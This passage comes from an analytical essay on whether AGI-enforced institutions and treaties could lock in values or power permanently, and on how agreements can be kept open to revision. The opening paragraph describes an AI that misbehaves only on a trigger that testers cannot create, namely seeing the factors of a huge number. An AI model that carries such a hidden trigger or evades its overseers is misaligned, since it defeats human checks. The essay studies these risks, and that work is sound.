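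Copies of the same AGI share its flaws, so if the original misunderstood something, nine copies judging a case are all likely to make the same mistake. If each instead had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong in only about one case in 1,100. Tests could miss a shared flaw if it appears only in situations the testers can't create. For example, a system might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a particular huge number, which are easy to recognise but practically impossible to compute. Finnveden and colleagues would rely on supervision and on tools for reading the AGI's thoughts, but no such tools are reliable yet.

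Cases the founders didn't foresee are even harder. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote, and two centuries later someone uploads a thousand copies of his mind to computers and claims a thousand votes. The original AGI has no information about mind copying, so it needs a briefing before it can decide, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the decision. Giving different briefings to several copies of the AGI makes this harder to exploit. But if those copies still disagree, the founders' intentions don't settle the question, and the AGI must either make up an answer or forbid people to copy themselves.

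An institution that feared drift enough could ban philosophical research, or even halt technological progress so that no new questions arose. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth because it could, if necessary, stagnate completely. Their best arguments are therefore for one of the least attractive forms of permanence. They concede that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal ones in practice.

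Finally, the institution must survive other threats, such as natural disasters and rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, civilisation would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. The argument therefore depends on an AI civilisation being hardier than ours. It probably would be, because it wouldn't catch diseases, and it could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked out the sun. Rebels would face loyal AI systems that outnumber the human population. The institution might not have to watch everyone closely, as long as it could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

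This last step assumes more than the others because it starts with an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing about what is feasible, not what is likely, and that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

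MacAskill adds that the method doesn't require a single world power. One country could use it within its own borders, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if they could verify the aims of each other's military and police AI.

### Reasons to doubt that anything lasts so long

Few political arrangements have lasted even a few centuries, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that states usually fall because of invasion, the death of leaders, new technology or rebellion, and that these would be much less of a threat to a world government run by loyal machines. But an analysis they mention, by the researcher Anders Sandberg, suggests that ageing matters less than people might expect. It estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, since a dictator who didn't age could still be brought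 down by a coup or a lost war.

In the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson criticises an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He objects that immortality gives an AI neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software can last forever in principle, but in practice it "consistently rots". As for control, he finds it easy to imagine a world in which many immortal beings compete. He thinks only one scenario in the book comes close to producing a permanent ruler, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everybody else, and he doubts it will happen.

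Reloading the original AGI is a fair answer to Hanson's point about values, since a firm can't restore its founders in the same way. The institution would still have to keep the old system running on new machines and explain a changed world to it, so some of what Hanson calls rot would remain. His point about control is harder to answer, because *AGI and Lock-in* assumes dominance. In a later essay, MacAskill argues that AI could speed up its own development so much that even a small lead would soon become decisive, but Hanson doubts that forecast.

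In his book, MacAskill favours giving humanity a long period of safety to reflect on its values before locking anything in. Hanson replies that a central authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long might itself become the permanent ruler.

### How short entrenchment could become long

A ruler could make their power permanent in stages. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the leaders of a world government who are fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

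Whether such a regime lasts depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. The table shows the chance that it has never lost power, assuming a 10 percent risk in the first period.

| Risk in later periods | After 5 periods | After 10 periods | After 50 periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Falls to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 79% | 74% | 63% | 0% |
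| Stays at 10% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |

If the risk halves each period, nearly all the danger comes in the first few periods, and the regime has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the risk falls more slowly, as in the middle row, the regime will eventually lose power, but that may take an extremely long time. Even if the risk stays constant, the regime can last a long time if the periods get longer. If the first period lasts 10 years and each one after it is twice as long as the one before, ten periods add up to 10,230 years, and the regime has a 35 percent chance of lasting that long.

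Finnveden and colleagues give several reasons why the risk might fall. Leaders could spread the work of securing stability over many years, using better technology as it became available. They could also secure their own position first and decide later which laws or values to make permanent. But leaders might have to start early anyway. If AI sped up wars and political upheavals along with everything else, they would need unusual stability just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Once they had built the surveillance and enforcement this required, extending that stability by another century might take little extra effort.

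The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have passed it. Their values have survived in modified form for about 250 years and could last much longer if the United States leads in AI and builds institutions that enforce them.

The same process could have good results. MacAskill describes a leading country that pauses AI development for a month to think, then decides it needs another month, and later several more. A reader commenting on the essay points out that a ruler who extends his power can want the same thing throughout, whereas people who extend a pause may change their minds about its purpose. A ruler can also change his mind, or leave power to an heir who disagrees with him, and that would raise the risk in the table unless he has handed the decision to a machine that keeps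 his original aims.

### Two tests of unalterable code

The closest thing in use today to an irrevocable commitment is a smart contract whose developers have given up the power to change it. In 2016, investors put about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, an investment fund that ran on such contracts. That June, an attacker found a mistake in the code. The fund paid out money before recording the withdrawal, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly. It took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly 50 million dollars, but the fund's rules prevented the attacker from spending it for several weeks.

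The contract gave nobody the power to reverse the theft, so in July most of Ethereum's users switched to new software that moved the money to another contract, where the investors could collect it. A minority objected that the code should be final and continued with the old software. Their version of the ledger, in which the theft was never reversed, still exists as Ethereum Classic.

Ethereum's users can therefore override a smart contract, but they seldom agree to do so. In 2017, a user accidentally disabled shared code and froze more than 500,000 of other people's ether. Developers proposed a rescue, but Ethereum's users never adopted it. Many users had a stake in recovering The DAO's money because it had held roughly a seventh of all ether, and the delay gave them time to organise. The victims of a smaller theft can't expect as much help.

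Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum, mixes many users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Six users sued, lost in the district court and appealed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). On 26 November 2024, the appeals court ruled that the service's unalterable smart contracts were not "property" under the sanctions law, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues' *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The developers had irrevocably given up control of the code, so nobody could control it or stop others from using it, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, and that included the contracts' creators, according to 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024).

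The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but prosecutors continued their case against one of the developers, Roman Storm. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash* reports that a jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to violate sanctions. A retrial on those charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison, is due to start on 26 April 2027. The judge has yet to decide whether the existing conviction stands.

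The state could not change the code, but it could punish a person who helped write it. The sanctions also made the service harder to use while they lasted, because many of the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks left out Tornado Cash transactions. Other firms included them, so the contracts kept working. The court was right that no single person could control the contracts. Ethereum's users could have disabled them by acting together, much as they did to reverse the theft in 2016, but they chose not to.

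The ruling might also encourage developers to make code unalterable. BCLP notes that the court's reasoning may not protect networks whose operators keep some control, so a developer who keeps an emergency switch could be more exposed to sanctions than one who removes it. Storm's prosecution weakens this incentive, since he was charged even though he had given up control.

A blockchain depends on people to run its software, so they can change its rules by running different software. They couldn't change a constitution this way if an AGI enforced it with its own power stations, factories and police, because the AGI wouldn't depend on them to keep running.

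## How to keep commitments open to revision

If an AI that enforces an agreement doesn't depend on the parties to keep running, they have to build in a way to change the agreement before they switch the AI on. However, an exit that lets parties correct honest mistakes also gives them some room to cheat. Suppose North and South let either side exceed the cap of 1,000 drones when it faces a new danger. North could use the clause if a hostile power appeared on its far border, but also if it merely wanted more drones and could make up a convincing danger.

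### What the right to revise is worth

Suppose an agreement brings its parties 10 now. Later it will bring another 10 with probability 0.7 or a loss of 30 with probability 0.3, and they will find out which before it happens. If the agreement is permanent, it is worth 10 + 7 − 9 = 8 on average. If they can drop it once they learn the loss is coming, it is worth 10 + 7 = 17.

Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in a way that splits the difference of 9 into two parts. If the parties could leave but learned nothing new, they would drop the agreement after the first period,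 because its later value averages −2, and end up with 10, which is 2 more than if they were stuck. Learning which case they are in adds the other 7, and only this part is option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. It doesn't depend on the parties disliking risk, and it disappears if they will never learn anything useful.

They could also wait and sign only once they know, which is worth 7 because they miss the first 10. If the possible loss were above about 33, rather than 30, waiting would be better than a permanent agreement, but it is never better than an agreement they can drop.

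A revisable agreement may be more likely to collapse. If the permanent version holds with probability 0.9 and is otherwise worth nothing, its value falls to 7.2. The revisable version is still better if it holds with a probability above about 0.42, so the parties can accept a much less reliable agreement in return for an exit. This assumes that a bad outcome is bad for everyone. If North loses 30 when South gains 40, North's exit takes the 40 away from South, and South may refuse to sign an agreement that allows it.

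### How much discretion to leave

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study someone who wants to save for later but expects to be tempted to spend. She can't foresee how much she will need, and nobody else can check. She will overspend if she ties up none of her money, but if she ties up all of it, she can't pay for an emergency. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition that many common distributions of needs satisfy, the best plan consists only of that minimum, with free choice above it. This lets her make moderate withdrawals, which might reflect a real need, and she loses nothing by ruling out the largest withdrawals she would be tempted to make, because no need could justify them.

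Amador and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning could support spending caps on governments, and it also applies to treaties. Suppose North needs between 600 and 1,000 drones, with every number in that range equally likely, and only North knows the true number. Its government always wants 100 more than it needs, and the harm grows with the square of the gap between what North has and what it needs. The best simple cap is 900. That is too low in the worst emergencies, but the cap prevents more harm from excess drones than it causes through shortages. If the government always wants 200 more, the best cap falls to 800. North would then choose 800 whatever it needed, so the cap would leave it no real discretion.

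If an outsider could verify the need, the trade-off would disappear, because the treaty could set the right number of drones for each situation. Better verification could make treaties more flexible without making them easier to abuse. For example, an AI arbitrator in a computing cluster that both states guard might read North's secret intelligence and report only how many drones the danger justifies. North could still give it forged intelligence, though.

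*A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the original results and showed that the best contract can include a penalty that wastes money, even for the person with the greatest need. A costly way out can be useful because people without a real need will be less willing to pay for it.

### Escape at a price

Trade agreements have for decades included escape clauses, which let a government suspend a promise temporarily without leaving the agreement, for instance by raising tariffs to protect a struggling industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such a clause works only if the cost of using it falls within a certain range above zero.

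Suppose exceeding the drone cap for a year is worth 5 to North in an ordinary year and 60 in an emergency, and South loses 20 in either case. If North broke the treaty outright, South would end it for good, and North would lose future benefits worth 50.

| Fee for exceeding the cap | What North does in an ordinary year | What North does in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pays and exceeds the cap | Pays and exceeds the cap |
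| 20 | Complies | Pays and exceeds the cap |
| 80 | Complies | Breaks the treaty for good |

Any fee between 5 and 50 gives the pattern in the middle row. A fee of 20, paid to South, also compensates South in full. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, nobody has to force a government to pay, because a government that wants the agreement to continue will do so anyway. The institution only has to confirm the payment. They add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since an unfavourable division of the gains matters less if a government can sometimes depart from the terms.

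Trade law's record fits the claim that governments and firms overuse an easy exit. Under the American escape clause, industries brought 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 led to protection. Complaints that a foreign firm is "dumping" goods at unfairly low prices offer a similar route to protection, but the importing country owes no compensation. Rosendorff and Milner count more than 2,000 uses of that route worldwide since 1970. The two figures cover different countries and periods, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

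A voluntary fee stops working when a party no longer cares about the agreement's future. If North expects to dominate South next year, the benefits it would lose by breaking the treaty might be worth only 3 to it instead of 50. It would then break the treaty rather than pay any fee above 3, and a fee that low would not deter it even in ordinary years. An enforcing AI that already held a deposit could still collect the fee. But no fee can make up for a breach that destroys South or gives North a permanent lead, so a treaty can sensibly sell the right to some extra drones for a year but not the right to launch a surprise attack.

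### Expiry dates and staged deals

Parties can also agree for a limited time. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries divided the market by quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their dominant shares, while African producers with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the limited term resolved this conflict because every country could accept quotas it would soon be able to renegotiate. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first agreement and the last.

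Koremenos also studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, most of which had a limited term. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she reports that just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones had one. Limited terms are more common where unforeseeable events could change who gains, as she had predicted in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). She warns against reading a short term as weak commitment. The coffee agreements changed their members' behavior more than many permanent human rights treaties have, and a series of short agreements can sustain cooperation for decades. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting, as well as uncertainty, influences how long states bind themselves.

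Rosendorff and Milner assumed that states use expiry dates less often than escape clauses because expiry dates are more burdensome. Koremenos's figures make that doubtful as a general claim. But many of the economic agreements she studied cover commodities, investment and finance, so general trade treaties may differ.

Temporary deals are also quicker to make. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no end date. This is likely because states bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Negotiators may also leave agreements on the hardest subjects open-ended, so the end date may not account for the whole difference.

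But an expiry date that everyone knows can start a race for bargaining position. Suppose North and South split 100 a year equally until 2040 and will then sign a new treaty for ten years. A side that spends 20 on weapons before the deadline, while the other spends nothing, can demand 60 a year instead of 50. Spending 20 would then bring in 10 more a year for ten years, or 100 in total, so both sides arm. Their efforts cancel out, they split the 100 equally again, and each is 20 poorer. Each also wants to start before the other, so the arming may begin well before 2040, and *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that the original deal might then unravel. Something like this happened to the Washington naval treaty of 1922. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave at the end of 1936, and its navy began designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted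 size.

A shorter follow-on treaty reduces the gain from arming. If the next treaty lasted only one year, arming would bring 10 and cost 20. Alternatively, an enforcing AI could end the treaty at random, with a 5 percent chance each year. The treaty would then last 20 years on average, and arming in any given year would bring an expected gain of only 5. Both remedies assume that weapons soon become obsolete, because a stockpile that lasted for decades would give its owner an advantage each time a treaty ended.

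States can also renegotiate in stages. The essay suggests that a first deal between great powers could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. This limits the damage if the first terms prove foolish. But if one side is much stronger by then, the new terms will favor it, and the weaker side will lose much of the protection it wanted from the first deal.

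A review date avoids part of the problem because the old terms continue unless the parties change them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. According to the essay, the signatories included this provision partly because they didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and it may have made the treaty possible. From 1991, any of the states that run the treaty's meetings could demand a review conference, but none did. Instead, they agreed that year to ban mining, with a possible review of the ban from 2048. A single case can't show that review dates prevent races, and Antarctica had little military value. But a state that wanted better terms had to persuade the others, whereas under an expiring treaty it could have waited for the terms to lapse.

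### Amendment by large majorities

A treaty with many members can let a large majority change the rules. If amending a ten-state treaty takes eight votes, one member can't block a useful change, and seven can't rewrite the treaty at the expense of the other three. Two states can't use this method unless they also give votes to someone else, because a majority of two requires both of them to agree.

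National constitutions provide the best evidence on whether easy amendment weakens a commitment. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and estimated their expected lifespan at about 19 years. Constitutions that were more detailed, or that more groups had helped to write, tended to last longer. So did those that were easier to amend, perhaps because a country that can't amend its constitution may have to replace it.

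However, a constitution can survive even when particular commitments in it do not. India has amended its constitution more than 100 times since 1950, so somebody who relied on a particular clause may have lost it. Stable countries may also find it easier to agree on amendments, in which case flexibility is partly a result of stability. The United States Constitution has lasted since 1789 even though it is very hard to amend, partly because courts have reinterpreted it.

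Politicians can often find a way around a formal threshold. In 2019, for example, the British Parliament avoided a two-thirds requirement for calling an early election by passing a new law with a simple majority. An AI enforcing the threshold could block such workarounds. Drafters who copy a two-thirds rule from an existing constitution might therefore make it much more rigid than it was originally, and should probably choose a lower threshold or a shorter term.

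### Protecting people who sign too early

Private deals over future wealth need other safeguards, because one party may not understand what it is giving up. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* discusses several, but states that none of them would allow all the good deals and block all the bad ones.

The simplest way to keep commitments open to revision is to cap what people may pledge, for example at 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. A family that sold its star credits too cheaply would still have the other 90 percent. How much of a deal's benefit survives the cap depends on the kind of deal. In the earlier gamble, one great power ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1, and each values its even chance at only 100. Suppose they agree that the winner will hand over just a tenth of its units.

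| Share the winner hands over | Winner ends with | Loser ends with | Value of the prospects to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| One tenth | 9,000 | 1,001 | about 3,000 |
| Half | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |

Committing a tenth of the resources secures about three fifths of the gain, because the first units matter most to the loser. The winner would also save only 1,000 by breaking the deal, instead of 5,000. But in Ava's moral bet with Ben, she gets only a tenth of the gain if both can stake only a tenth of what they have, because every unit is worth the same to her within each outcome. A cap on private deals also needs a register, or people could pledge the same tenth to several buyers.

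A second safeguard would admit only people who can show that they understand a deal. The essay compares this with the checks on organ donation and assisted dying, where people disagree about how strict the checks should be. Even a fairly good test would admit many people who don't understand the deal. Suppose a quarter of applicants understand it, and the test passes 90 percent of them but also 20 percent of the rest. Then 40 percent of those who pass don't understand the deal, compared with 75 percent of all applicants. The test would also exclude some people who understood the deal and needed it. Whoever sets the test could use it to reserve good deals for their friends.

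Third, the parties could agree that a future AI model will void the deal if it finds that one of them badly misjudged the terms, given what people could have known at the time. This standard would be much broader than the ones courts now use to cancel contracts. In the case of the household that sold its claim for 20, a capable model with records from the time of the sale might estimate how likely a windfall had looked then, and so determine whether the household had accepted a bad price or was just unlucky.

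Every loser would have a reason to appeal to such a judge. If it mistook regret for error in one fair deal out of five, a promise to pay 100 in the bad case would be worth 80, and buyers would offer less for it. A ruling would also come too late if the buyer had spent the money or moved it out of reach, so the stakes would have to stay in escrow until the appeal period ended. The developer of the judging model would gain the same kind of power as the developer of an AI arbitrator. The essay also points out that a voluntary clause does little for reckless people, who are least likely to ask for one, and considers making the clause compulsory for deals over future income.

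### Early deals or delay

Many people who worry about lock-in would rather postpone all such deals until society is wiser. The essay agrees that this is often right, but argues that some deals can only be made early because they depend on shared uncertainty about who will win or how rich society will become. It adds that early deals can be fairer, because parties who don't yet know which of them will be stronger can't use their strength to dictate terms. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Parties to early deals would know more about their position than the people Rawls imagined, since the United States and China already know that they are stronger than nearly everyone else.

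The essay favours permitting a small set of deals first and adding others gradually. It most strongly supports power-sharing between great powers, which it also describes as the hardest to arrange. Among private deals, it treats staking present wealth as fairly safe and committing large shares of future income or political influence as riskier.

Societies stop children from signing long employment contracts or taking on debt because children don't fully grasp what they would be giving up. Today's leaders may be in a similar position with respect to the resources of other stars, which is a reason to delay binding commitments. Delay also has risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects decisions that are hard to reverse to arrive in rapid succession once AI speeds up research, so events may settle a decision that a government postpones. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option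 value" arguments* adds that delay can miss a window of opportunity, and that it helps only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) suggests that the United States commit in advance to stopping frontier AI development for one month, and hosting an international convention, when AI begins to accelerate technological progress dramatically. That point would be defined beforehand, and experts guided by technical benchmarks would decide when the world had reached it. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital beings.

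MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough for politicians to see what is happening and for AI to help them think, but before one country has become far more powerful than the others. Great powers would also need to agree to share power before then, so the convention might be a natural place to negotiate. He acknowledges that the plan is only a sketch. It would fail if progress took days instead of months, or if the leading country was less than a month ahead and didn't dare to stop. The promise to pause would also need a commitment device, which MacAskill suggests machine learning researchers could provide by agreeing to stop work if the government broke the promise.

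A month is very little time to negotiate treaties on so many subjects. Agreements with an end date take about half as long to negotiate, so delegates would probably do best to aim for temporary ones. They could then extend the convention or meet again, which MacAskill also has in mind.

Making early deals revisable would remove much of the disagreement, but it doesn't work for all of them. A deal that serves as insurance, for example, fails if either side can cancel it after the loss. If the United States and China agreed to share future resources, the winner would want to revise the shares once it knew that it had won. If the deal allowed this, its chance of holding could fall far below the 0.42 in the earlier calculation. The parties would therefore have to fix the shares while keeping other matters open to revision, such as how each side may use its resources and what it owes to countries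 that never signed. This separation is harder to maintain than to draft, because a new rule about use can take away most of a share's value.

### Who holds the power to amend

Whoever can give an enforcing AI new instructions can control it, so the easiest way to take control of the AI is through the procedure for amending the agreement. If North and South must both approve any amendment, neither can misuse this power alone. But together they could waive every penalty whenever that suited them both, which may remove the deterrent and would leave outsiders with no protection.

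The designers of a commitment could give digital keys to seven people and require five of them to approve a change. Suppose each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are corrupt is about 1 in 5,700. If each also has a 10 percent chance of losing the key or refusing to cooperate, the chance that at least three are unavailable, which would block any change, is about 1 in 39. Requiring only four keys reduces that risk to about 1 in 370 but raises the risk of corrupt keyholders taking control to the same level. These figures are optimistic, since a government that appoints several keyholders will choose people who tend to become corrupt or uncooperative together.

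The rules could also differ by type of change. Three keys might be enough to suspend an enforcer that seemed to be malfunctioning, while increasing its powers might require six keys and a year's public notice. The delay would give people time to discover a bribe. But North could exploit the easier rule by corrupting three keyholders and building its extra drones while the enforcer was suspended.

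Outsiders affected by a commitment could be given some power over its terms. If two states, North and South, sign a treaty dividing a river, a third state, East, could have a veto over any clause that affects its water. That would protect East well, but if every affected country had a veto, each could hold out for a large payment, and there might be no treaty. A right to call a review, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty, is weaker and easier to grant. East could use it to make North and South justify the division in public, and an arbitrator could award East water or compensation if its losses exceeded a limit set in the treaty.

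Later generations can't sign, vote or bargain, so someone else has to represent them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review what they do but can't block their decisions. An AI advocate could do the same job, with access to every negotiation. In either case, people alive today would choose the advocate and write the instructions, and they might choose one who concludes that future people will share their preferences.

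A more direct method is to let later generations decide for themselves. An agreement could lapse unless the people then alive renewed it, but that would bring back the race before the deadline and allow either side to demand concessions for its consent. New York's constitution has a milder rule, which requires a vote every 20 years on whether to hold a convention to revise it and keeps the existing text in force in the meantime. In the most recent vote, in 2017, voters rejected a convention. An enforcing AI could be built to hold such a vote and obey the result, even if the result was to shut it down. The vote would mean little if the current rulers could decide who took part, which might become easy if they could create millions of artificial citizens who shared their views. The rule on who counts as a voter would therefore need stronger protection than almost anything else in the agreement,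 although the people writing it would know very little about the minds it would apply to.
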